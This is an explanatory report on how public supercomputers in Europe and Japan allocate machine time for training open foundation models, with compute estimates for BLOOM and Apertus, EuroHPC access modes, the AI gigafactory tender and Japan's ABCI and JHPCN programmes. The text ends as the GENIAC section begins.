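# Public research supercomputers as a route to open foundation models

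## What is a public research supercomputer, and why do open models need one?

A public research supercomputer is a large shared computer, funded mainly by governments and run for research by a public or university centre. Governments have bought these machines for decades for uses such as weather forecasting and climate research. More recently, research groups and companies in Europe, Japan and the United States have used them to train large AI models, which they then published for anyone to download. They get the machine time free or at a subsidised price.

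The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) uses the broader term "public compute" for any policy that spends public money to get computing power to particular groups, including vouchers for private cloud services and partnerships with companies. A government's own supercomputer costs much more, in the hundreds of millions or even billions. Britain cancelled one planned machine estimated to cost about £900 million.

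Several governments sometimes share one supercomputer because of the expense. Half the capacity of LUMI, in Finland, belongs to a consortium of countries and is divided in proportion to what each paid, according to LUMI's *Get Started* page. The page also describes a Europe-wide quota under EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers. The institution that operates a machine is called its hosting centre. CSC hosts LUMI, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) hosts Alps, the largest Swiss system.

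### Machine time

A commercial cloud customer picks the chips, pays by the hour and can start as soon as the provider has some free. To use a public supercomputer, a group has to apply. If it succeeds, it gets an allocation, which is a fixed amount of machine time awarded to a named project for a fixed period. This time is often free. Projects at CSC, for example, apply for "billing units" and use them up as they compute, but don't receive an invoice. However, TalTech, a university in Estonia, lists a price of 0.35 euros for an hour on one of LUMI's AI chips.

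A project also has a weaker claim to its allocation than to cloud computing it has paid for. New projects at CSC generally start small and ask for more once they have shown they can use their initial allocation. Under the LUMI (2026) cut-off policy, which covers the larger non-industrial projects, a project keeps only 60% of its allocation after six months unless it has already used more than 40%. For example, a project with a million hours that spends most of its first six months preparing data and uses only 300,000 hours loses another 400,000. The remaining 300,000 may not be enough for the model it had planned.

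An academic supercomputing centre has to serve climate modellers, physicists and AI groups on the same equipment, while the big cloud companies run uniform clusters used only for AI. Experts who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute said that AI projects often need flexible access on demand, and that bidding for time on a large shared system suits them less well.

Centres count machine time in two main units. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor used for AI. A node-hour is one hour's use of a server containing several GPUs. On LUMI, one node-hour equals four GPU-hours, according to its documentation. Centres usually count the time a project reserves, even if it does no work in that time. Under the *Resource Accounting Policy* of IT4Innovations, a Czech national centre, projects use up node-hours for as long as they hold the nodes, even if the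 nodes sit idle.

GPU-hours from different machines are not directly comparable. LUMI's AMD chip in practice behaves like two GPUs, but LUMI counts it as one. Alps uses NVIDIA chips with a different design. To compare whole machines, analysts often convert their capacity to H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. To compare training runs, it is better to count the arithmetic operations performed.

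### Open models and their cost

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Most of those trained on public supercomputers are language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What a model learns is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually. A model often has many billions of them.

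An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run and adapt the model, but they can't check what went into it or repeat the training. A fully open model also comes with its training data (or a recipe for rebuilding it), code and documentation. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, complain that developers of open-weight models often reveal very little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

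Apertus is the most useful example of a fully open model from a public machine, because its developers published so much about the training run. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with CSCS on the Alps supercomputer and released 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions in September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a successor, also trained on Alps.

The main training run for the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million GPU-hours, so each euro in the hourly price of a GPU adds about six million euros to the bill. A company can hope to earn that back by selling access to the model, and if it publishes only the weights, it still keeps the data and training recipe to itself. A group that publishes everything gives competitors what they need to build the same model, and it usually has no product to sell, so it is hard to see who would lend it the money. Coles,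 Schuppli and colleagues (2026) write in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the cost and the difficulty of the engineering have together largely restricted this kind of training to the private sector.

Open-weight models clearly don't need public supercomputers, since Meta, Google and Alibaba have all paid for their own and given the weights away. Even fully open models have other sponsors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name two non-profit groups, EleutherAI and Allen AI, among the few that publish more than weights. But a university consortium that wants to publish everything, and needs millions of GPU-hours to do it, has very few places to ask for them. Some governments have started to see this as their responsibility. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes efforts around the world to get computing power to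 organisations that create public goods, and a fully open model could reasonably count as one.

### How much computing a model takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that these chips handle. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

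C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

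The estimate comes from 2020 work at OpenAI, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, calls it widely used. It leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to each other. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the estimate is less accurate for models trained mainly on very long documents. The error is small for ordinary training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the estimate and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

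A mixture-of-experts model, a common design, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are unused for any given token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared the estimate based on active parameters with a fuller count. The two stayed close whatever share of the network was active, and grew closer as the models got larger.

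It is also possible to start from the machine:

C = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Some duties in EU law depend on a model's training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method of estimating it, with a 30% margin of error.

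Apertus makes a good test, since both sets of numbers are public. It is not a mixture-of-experts model, so all 70 billion parameters count, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote a short script that adds up all the major operations in the network, including attention. They got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more than the shortcut gives.

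Six million GPU-hours is 21.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing 6.3 × 10^24 operations by that gives roughly 290 trillion operations (290 teraFLOP) per second for each chip. NVIDIA (2023) lists a peak of 990 teraFLOP per second for this chip, the GH200, with the 16-bit numbers that are standard in training. The datasheet also lists a figure twice as high, which assumes a special pattern in which half of the parameters are zero. Apertus therefore ran at about 30% of peak, or 32% using the developers' own FLOP count, which is toward the lower end of the normal range.

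The developers' speed measurements are also consistent with this. With 4,096 GPUs running, each processed 723 tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take about 5.8 million GPU-hours.

The 6 million GPU-hours is a minimum, because it leaves out loading the model, the slow early stretches, crashes and downtime. With a working setup and a realistic allowance for overheads, the developers think the same run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That would occupy well over a third of the GH200 chips in Alps. EPFL's *Apertus* page puts CSCS's total contribution at more than 10 million GPU-hours, which includes research on other foundation models as well as the language model. A group that based its application only on the formula and the utilisation it hoped for would request too little computing time.

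### BLOOM on Jean Zay

The use of public supercomputers to train open foundation models began in France with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. A collaboration called BigScience built it in 2021 and 2022. The project started when GENCI, the French state's supercomputing company, granted it time on Jean Zay. GENCI owns this government-funded supercomputer, and IDRIS, a national research centre, operates it. The AI company Hugging Face and French language researchers founded the collaboration. More than 1,200 people eventually signed up, and hundreds of them contributed.

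In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) wrote that they undertook the project because only well-resourced organisations could afford to train large models, which excluded most researchers. The same reason still appears in nearly every proposal of this kind. They report that before BigScience, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 NVIDIA A100 chips for about three and a half months, using 1,082,990 GPU-hours, and released the model and code in 2022 under a "Responsible AI License".

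The same arithmetic applies to BLOOM and shows how much the demands on public machines grew in three years. The compute, speed and utilisation figures below come from the two formulas, using the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOP per second.

| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus 70B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
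| Tokens per parameter | about 2 | about 214 |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | about 1.1 million | about 6 million |
| Average speed per chip | 99 teraFLOP/s | 290 teraFLOP/s |
| Utilisation | about 32% | about 30% |

Apertus has well under half of BLOOM's parameters but took sixteen times the compute, nearly all because it was trained on more data. While BLOOM was still training, new research on how models scale suggested that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Le Scao and colleagues responded by adding 25 billion tokens to the 341 billion they had planned, which was about all they could do so late in the run. Later teams used far more text relative to the size of their models. Because chips had also become faster, GPU-hours rose only five or six times, but that still turned a request for about a million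 hours into one for six million or more.

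## How does Europe decide who gets machine time?

A European group that needs a million GPU-hours can apply to EuroHPC, which awards time on supercomputers across Europe, or to the countries that host the machines, which keep a share of the time and award it under their own rules. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building fully open models for European languages, has received time through both routes.

### EuroHPC and its share of the machines

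The EU created EuroHPC in 2018 as a separate legal body with its own funding, based in Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). At least ten of those states are outside the EU, which has 27 members.

The four EuroHPC machines that matter most for open models are LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany, which is the most powerful. Many of EuroHPC's machines now belong to "AI Factories". EuroHPC oversees 19 of these, each combining a supercomputer suited to AI with staff, data facilities and training courses for its users.

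EuroHPC's percentages usually refer to its own share of machine time, which on LUMI is about half. In mid-2025, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allowed companies' AI projects up to 30% of EuroHPC's time and scientific AI projects up to 25%, or at most 15% and 12.5% of the whole machine on LUMI. At least 45% of EuroHPC's time remained for everything else, including climate models and physics simulations. EuroHPC's March 2026 overview lists its AI tracks without percentages, so the caps may have changed.

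EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* opens the EU's share of machine time to researchers, public authorities and companies in any member state, and in other countries that have joined the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe funding programmes. Applicants don't have to be based in the country that hosts the machine. A team in Lisbon, for example, has trained a model in Barcelona.

### An application, step by step

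EuroHPC JU's 2024 call "AI and Data-Intensive Applications" was open to companies, public bodies and research organisations. Applicants filled in an online form and attached a document describing the project and its work plan. EuroHPC's peer-review office first checked the paperwork and rejected any application that used an outdated version of the template, although the applicant could try again at the next cut-off date.

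Staff at the hosting centre then judged whether the project was technically feasible on their machine. This is a hurdle for AI groups. LUMI, for example, uses AMD chips, so a team whose software runs only on NVIDIA hardware would have trouble there. A project the centre rejected got no machine time, however good its science was.

Two independent experts reviewed the proposals that remained, using three criteria:

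- **Excellence:** the quality and merit of the project.
- **Innovation and impact:** how new the project is and what it could contribute.
- **Quality and efficiency of the implementation:** whether the work plan is good enough to deliver the project.

Each of the three criteria carried a score from 0 to 5, with decimals allowed. A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total, so scoring 3 on all of them was not enough.

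EuroHPC then gave hours to the passing proposals in the order they had arrived, until the hours for that cut-off ran out. Scores didn't affect the order, so a proposal with a perfect 15 could lose to one with a 10 that had arrived earlier. This makes the process faster, since nobody has to rank a climate application against a language model, but it also favors groups that have an application ready to send.

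Every successful project on a given machine got the same fixed amount. The last column below is the total on offer divided by that amount, rounded down.

| Machine | Node-hours on offer | Fixed allocation (node-hours) | Projects it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 545,865 | 50,000 | 10 |
| LUMI | 351,455 | 35,000 | 10 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 129,377 | 32,000 | 4 |
| MeluXina (Luxembourg) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1 |
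| Karolina (Czech Republic) | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1 |
| Vega (Slovenia) | 7,100 | 7,100 | 1 |

On LUMI, 35,000 node-hours is 140,000 GPU-hours. Training BLOOM took nearly eight times as many GPU-hours, and the main Apertus run took more than forty times as many. The chips differ, but not by enough to account for these differences. The call suited groups that wanted to train a small model or adapt an existing one. Tower, a family of translation models from the Portuguese company Unbabel, got its time on MareNostrum 5 this way. Its developers took existing models and continued training them on about 20 billion more tokens, a tiny fraction of the 15 trillion used to train Apertus.

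For researchers, the AI for Science mode has succeeded this call. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) keeps the technical review, the expert review, the three criteria and the first-come order. The call page doesn't list the pass marks, so the minimums of 3 and 10 are certain only for 2024. Allocations now last six months, down from a year in the 2024 call.

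Under the mid-2025 policy, research projects that already had EU funding passed without further evaluation and had priority for AI for Science time. The same applied on the industrial side to winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds startups. Access for these groups therefore depended mainly on the earlier decision to give them a grant. This avoids reviewing the same project twice, but groups without EU money have to compete for the time that funded projects leave over.

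Winners can't have machine time added to an award afterwards. The 2024 rules also required a final report within three months of the project's end, and a missing report could disqualify later applications from anyone in the research group. Users had to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications and promise not to use the results for military purposes.

### Access modes

EuroHPC calls each of its application routes an access mode. It has one set of modes for AI and an older set for scientific computing in general, and a project that wants to train a language model can apply under either. The table combines details from EuroHPC's own overviews, LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, and *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), a study for the Berlin think tank interface.

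| Access mode | Users | Size and length | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and startups new to supercomputers | Small | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies and startups with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Small companies and startups with large AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU-hours, for 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days, with cut-off dates |
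| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects | Fixed amount, for 6 months | Up to 1 month after a cut-off |
| Regular | Any field with large computing needs | Large, for 12 months | 4 months of review |
| Extreme Scale | Any field with extremely large computing needs | Very large, for 12 months | 6 months of review |

Groups can also test code through the Benchmark and Development modes, which have monthly cut-offs and a two-week wait. These modes are useful to a group that needs to show how its training software performs on a machine before requesting a large amount of time there.

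The first three modes are free for small companies and startups, while larger companies can buy time at commercial rates. Playground and Fast Lane accept applications at any time. A panel of experts evaluates applications for Large Scale.

Fast Lane's limit of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months, whereas Apertus trained on up to 4,096 at once. A startup could use that allocation to adapt an existing model to legal or medical texts, but not to train a competitive general model from scratch.

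The waiting times in the table also exclude the wait for the next cut-off. AI for Science had six cut-offs in 2026, about two months apart for most of the year, so a group that had just missed one might wait three months in all. Extreme Scale has two cut-offs a year, so a group that just misses one could wait about a year before it can start training, with six months until the next cut-off and another six for the review. This affects universities most, because the industrial modes are for companies and AI for Science gives a fixed amount. A university group that wants over a million GPU-hours has to use Extreme Scale or find some special arrangement.

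### Large model projects

EuroLLM, which aims to build open models from scratch for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, got its machine time through Extreme Scale. In a talk at EuroHPC's annual summit, André Martins of Unbabel and the University of Lisbon put the grant at 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 (Martins, 2025, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*). That equals a little over 4% of the machine's 4,480 GPUs running for a year. By March 2025 the team had finished models with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters and was preparing one with 22 billion.

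The largest awards have come from outside the ordinary calls. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM received more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 through what EuroHPC calls strategic access. It was the first AI project to get such access at several centres, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). The award is about six times EuroLLM's grant and nominally more than the main Apertus run took. However, the hours can't all go into one model. A single training run normally stays on one machine because its chips have to exchange data constantly, and these four machines don't all use the same kind of chip. OpenEuroLLM planned to use the time mainly to prepare for its flagship models, with experiments on smaller models to decide the design of the larger ones.

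EuroHPC has also offered machine time as a prize. The first competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, was part of the EU-funded AI-BOOST project. Unbabel, one of the winners, received 2 million GPU-hours, which Martins said the company would use on Leonardo for a new version of Tower. That was more time than EuroLLM got from the largest regular access mode.

The second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, opened in February 2026 and had only one winner. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the winner would train a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters and would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for a year. The conditions narrowed the field a great deal. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), from the centre that hosts Leonardo, lists them:

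- A private company had to lead the project, though universities could take part.
- The applicants had to be established in the EU and under EU control.
- They had to have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters.
- They needed expertise in all the official EU languages.
- The winner had to publish the model's weights and architecture.

Very few European organisations have trained a model with over 100 billion parameters, and a university consortium like the one behind Apertus couldn't have led a bid. Applicants had two months to respond. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

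It is possible to check roughly whether the prize is big enough for the task. JUPITER has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips of the same Grace Hopper family as those in Alps. Running 2.5% of them for a year gives 5.3 million GPU-hours, and the real prize could be larger because the percentage applies to all of EuroHPC's machines together. Suppose the model uses all 400 billion parameters for every token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did:

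6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At the average speed per chip that Apertus reached, this would take about 34 million GPU-hours, more than six times JUPITER's contribution. But the organisers expected a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If only 40 billion were active, training on the same amount of text would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours, which is within JUPITER's contribution.

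So the winner can probably train a model of the required size. The other aim, to outperform the best existing systems, looks much harder. JUPITER's contribution equals 600 chips for a year, and even several times that would be tiny next to the leading companies' clusters. xAI's Colossus, for example, already had 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Lemke and Schneider.

### National routes

Host countries can award their machine time faster or concentrate it on fewer projects, because they don't have to serve the whole of Europe. Finland runs its own call for very large projects on LUMI. In May 2025, seven months before its EuroHPC award, OpenEuroLLM won its first computing grant through that call, 1.5 million GPU-hours for one year (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The team used it to test ways of cleaning and mixing training data, which has to be done before any large training run.

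In France, GENCI awards time on the national machines, as it did for BLOOM. French machines have since supported smaller open models. Martins lists CroissantLLM, with 1.3 billion parameters, on Jean Zay, and EuroBERT, a family with up to about 2 billion parameters, on Adastra.

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer isn't part of EuroHPC, and CSCS, the centre that runs it, helped build Apertus as well as supplying its computing time. CSCS contributed about as much computing time in total as OpenEuroLLM got from four EuroHPC machines together. The Swiss project had a large practical advantage over an award split between four centres, because all its hours were on one system with the same kind of chip and the people who ran the machine had a direct interest in making the training work.

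The national route requires a large machine in the country and a government or centre that wants a language model, and most European countries have neither. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained its TildeOpen model, which has more than 30 billion parameters, on LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. For developers in countries like Latvia, EuroHPC is almost the only public option for a model of that size.

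### Complaints about speed and fit

Martins told the 2025 summit that the review process was too slow, and that "a wait of 6 months kills EU's competitiveness". He was talking about EuroLLM's experience with a large grant, though he said there had been no big problems overall. A team that designs a model in January and starts training in July may find that newer open-weight models have already surpassed it. Martins suggested automatically renewing projects that were delivering results, so that they could continue without a break. He also wanted EuroHPC to encourage or require its AI users to publish their models, data and code.

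EuroHPC opened the AI for Science call less than a month after the talk and promised access within a month of each cut-off. This only partly addresses the complaint. The 2024 AI call, which Tower used, had already promised access within a month. EuroLLM had to use the slow route because it needed more hours than the fast one offered, and EuroHPC's March 2026 overview still lists six months for Extreme Scale. Strategic access for OpenEuroLLM addresses the complaint better, but this kind of access helps only the projects that EuroHPC selects.

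A large award can justify a slow review. EuroLLM's 1.68 million GPU-hours would cost nearly 600,000 euros at the 0.35 euros per GPU-hour that TalTech lists for LUMI, and public funders commonly take months to review research grants of that size. But automatic renewal seems like the best of Martins's suggestions, because a funder doesn't have to repeat the full review each time a successful project needs more hours. It would shorten the wait for teams with a track record and leave the first review as careful as before.

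Lemke and Schneider examined the first 13 AI Factories, looking at the size of the machines, the partners in each consortium and the surrounding economy. They concluded that the AI Factories suit researchers who want to train medium-sized models but won't be enough to drive commercial AI in Europe. Eleven of the 13 consortia had a university or research partner, but only a little over half had a private-sector partner or one whose role was to support companies. Nine covered at least five economic sectors, so they offered general computing services more than help with a particular local industry.

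Lemke and Schneider also compared the access rules with commercial clouds. A company that finds it needs twice as many chips can pay a cloud provider for more, if the provider has them. An AI Factory user has a fixed allocation for at most twelve months, and may then have to apply again and wait. They thought some companies would therefore prefer to pay for private computing power, and recommended that AI Factories help successful users move to commercial providers.

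The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lemke and Schneider counted partners and sectors but didn't measure how many companies had applied, how long they had waited or what they had built. Many of the factories were too new for that. A supercomputer with no startup association in its consortium might still have many startup users. Martins described, for example, how Unbabel used EuroHPC time to develop models that led to a commercial translation product.

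The study is more encouraging for open models than its main conclusion suggests. Features such as academic partners and fixed amounts of free machine time make AI Factories a poor fit for a fast-growing company, but they matter less to a university group that wants to train one model and publish it. Lemke and Schneider cite the Swiss 70-billion-parameter model as evidence of what comparable public machines can do. University groups still lack access to enough chips at once, since most of the machines are much smaller than JUPITER and all of them have other users.

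### Buying time from gigafactories

The EU plans much larger machines called AI gigafactories, and in July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia to build up to seven of them. Companies will lead these projects and raise most of the money. EuroHPC and the participating governments will buy part of the computing time, making them large customers of machines they don't own.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two groups, or lots. The sizes are minimums in H100-equivalents. For comparison, the specifications put JUPITER at about 24,000.

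| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Size in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The EU plans to spend €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second. Participating states must at least match that, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion. Only the first phase has firm funding. The €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments haven't yet agreed.

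The EU also caps its contribution at 17% of what a project spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, a large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone. EuroHPC estimates the whole cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, so a project near the bottom of that range would get well under the maximum.

Payments begin when a site is ready to operate and continue for five years. In phase 1, a large project would get at least €400 million from the EU and the states together, or €80 million a year. The bids will determine the price per hour. At an illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, €80 million would buy the public side 40 million GPU-hours a year. That is about 11% of the smallest allowed machine's yearly capacity and more than six times what the main Apertus run used.

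Only part of this time would be for training. The specifications describe three layers of service: access to the hardware, a managed platform for developing models, and finished models ready for direct use. The third layer is meant for public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. In the first contracts, it accounts for half of the public time at medium sites and 40% at large ones, although the buyers can change the mix by up to 10%.

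Training a foundation model also takes thousands of chips at once, which the tender doesn't guarantee. When public buyers ask for a single block of the machine for a very large training run, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis", so it could refuse if work for its commercial customers on the same machine was in the way. On a machine like Alps, by contrast, the hosting centre can clear thousands of chips for a project it supports.

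Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank, objects to the business model. The operators need large customers besides governments, and the tender allows these to be global cloud companies. Open Future argues that a project meant to make Europe less dependent on American technology companies may therefore rely on them for revenue. It also doubts that European demand will grow in a way that requires such enormous sites. The tender partly addresses the dependence by requiring that a company under European control coordinate each project, and that bidders starting with a few big customers show how they will bring in more European ones over time. Whether this works depends on how many European companies want the capacity at the price offered, which nobody knows yet.

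The timetable for the AI gigafactories has already slipped. Eighteen member states signed up to buy machine time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, and bids were due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the date to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. Having no bids three weeks before a deadline isn't strong evidence of low interest, since consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline again for medium sites, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their share of the funding, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

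At the end of November the deadline for large sites moved again, to 30 December. The news agency report *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (El Derecho, 2026) names one consortium preparing a bid for a large site: the Spanish and Catalan governments with Banco Santander, ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. They will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to get the first phase running, so researchers probably won't be able to use a gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

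## How does Japan support open model training?

Japan gives research groups free or discounted time on public supercomputers to train models, much as Europe does. Its economy ministry, METI, also pays part of developers' computing bills through GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge). GENIAC has no supercomputer of its own, and its winners often rent chips from commercial cloud companies.

*Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia* (Oda, 2025) lists who funded what in fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). The economy ministry, METI, supported GENIAC and ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI. The education and science ministry, MEXT, supported work at the University of Tokyo, the research institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII). NICT, an institute under the communications ministry, builds its own models. LLM-jp, a fully open model project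 that NII organises, has drawn on several of these sources since 2023.

### ABCI

AIST, a national research institute, has run ABCI since 2018. The current version, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025. It has 766 nodes with eight NVIDIA H200 chips each, or 6,128 in total, according to AIST's *ABCI 3.0*. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so the machine has about 6,100 H100-equivalents, a quarter of JUPITER's total. Takano, Takizawa and colleagues (2024) report in *ABCI 3.0* that it is 7 to 13 times as fast as the previous version.

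Anyone who pays the standard fee can apply to use ABCI. Open model projects usually want the discounted rate, which AIST offers under a programme called 開発加速利用, or "development acceleration use". ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* sets three requirements:

- The project has to work on advanced AI, for example by training models, preparing training data or evaluating systems.
- The applicant has to agree to the publication of its name, the person responsible, the project's theme and a summary, and has to submit a results report every year.
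- The applicant has to be a university, public institution or non-profit in Japan, or the work has to be part of a project with public research funding.

Staff check each application against these requirements and look at the content of the project. Unlike EuroHPC's call, this one has no scores or pass marks. Until March 2025, small companies qualified for the discount on size alone, but ABCI's *Changes to Application Requirements for Development Acceleration Use* (2025) ended that. A startup now needs a public grant or contract first, so its access depends mainly on an earlier funding decision, as it does for EU-funded projects at EuroHPC.

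Users pay in points. Reserving one node for a day costs 270 points at the discounted rate. For fiscal 2026, ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) announced a further 15% off for "frontier AI" projects that reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days. The smallest such reservation provides 552,960 GPU-hours and costs 660,960 points, compared with 777,600 without the extra discount. Reservations must fall between July 2026 and the end of March 2027, which is long enough to train a very large model. A group with 115 nodes, 15% of the machine, could fit all 6 million GPU-hours of the main Apertus run into those nine months, but it would have to find the money and persuade ABCI to commit that much of the machine.

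Paying for ABCI also doesn't guarantee full speed. To keep the system stable, ABCI sometimes limits the power its chips can draw, without compensating users. In 黒橋 (Kurohashi, 2026), *知識基盤の構築*, NII's director general, Sadao Kurohashi, reports that when his staff ran a finished model on an ABCI node, the power limit held it to about two-thirds of its normal speed. Training may slow by more or less than that, but a group planning a run of several months would need to allow for it.

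ABCI's publication requirements for users are light. Besides the annual report, users have to acknowledge ABCI in their papers and tell it in advance about presentations and press releases. ABCI also encourages them to share know-how on technical blogs. The programme does not require them to release a model's weights, data or code.

### University machines and Fugaku

Nine universities and two research institutes jointly run mdx, a platform on which researchers can set up their own computing environments. One way to get time on mdx is through JHPCN, a network of eight university computing centres that also awards time on the centres' own supercomputers. The time is free, and each award lasts one fiscal year.

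JHPCN's *2026年度 学際大規模情報基盤共同利用・共同研究拠点 公募型共同研究課題 募集要項* (2025) requires a group of at least two researchers, led by someone who works at a university, research institute or company in Japan. Reviewers consider whether the science is sound, the plan is feasible, and the project needs the facilities and crosses disciplines. They also favour projects that try to get their software and databases widely used, and just putting them online isn't enough. Projects must be for peaceful purposes. JHPCN normally publishes the final reports, and the groups keep the rights to what they produce.

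JHPCN's awards of computer time are far too small to train a large model. It values the time in yen and allows each project at most 1 million yen's worth on mdx, or 3 million yen's worth on the machines of a single centre. On Miyabi, a supercomputer with the same GH200 chips as Alps, the limit is 86,400 GPU-hours, about 1.4% of what the main Apertus run used. A group could use that to test a design or train a small model.

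LLM-jp presumably had a different arrangement with mdx. *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC* (Kurohashi, 2025) lists 128 of mdx's A100 chips among the project's main resources in both 2024 and 2025. At the price JHPCN uses for A100 chips at the University of Tokyo, a million yen would pay for only about ten days on 128 chips.

RIKEN's supercomputer Fugaku has no GPUs, only general-purpose processors (CPUs), which suit physics simulations better than AI training. RIKEN and a group of universities and companies nevertheless used it to train Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters, and published the weights in 2024. Oda describes RIKEN's language-model work on Fugaku as an experiment. The larger Japanese models later trained on public machines used ABCI's GPUs, so Fugaku-LLM is now mostly of historical interest.

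RIKEN offers several ways to get access to the Fugaku supercomputer. *「富岳」アプリケーションサービス課題 利用マニュアル* (RIKEN, 2025) covers the one for companies that offer software services on the machine. These companies pay fees and file a usage report, and RIKEN publishes information about their projects.

### GENIAC

NEDO, a government funding agency, runs the GENIAC calls with METI. According to METI's *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, the programme held calls in November 2023, February 2024 and July 2024. More followed in 2025 and 2026. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) sets out the rules for the January 2026 call.

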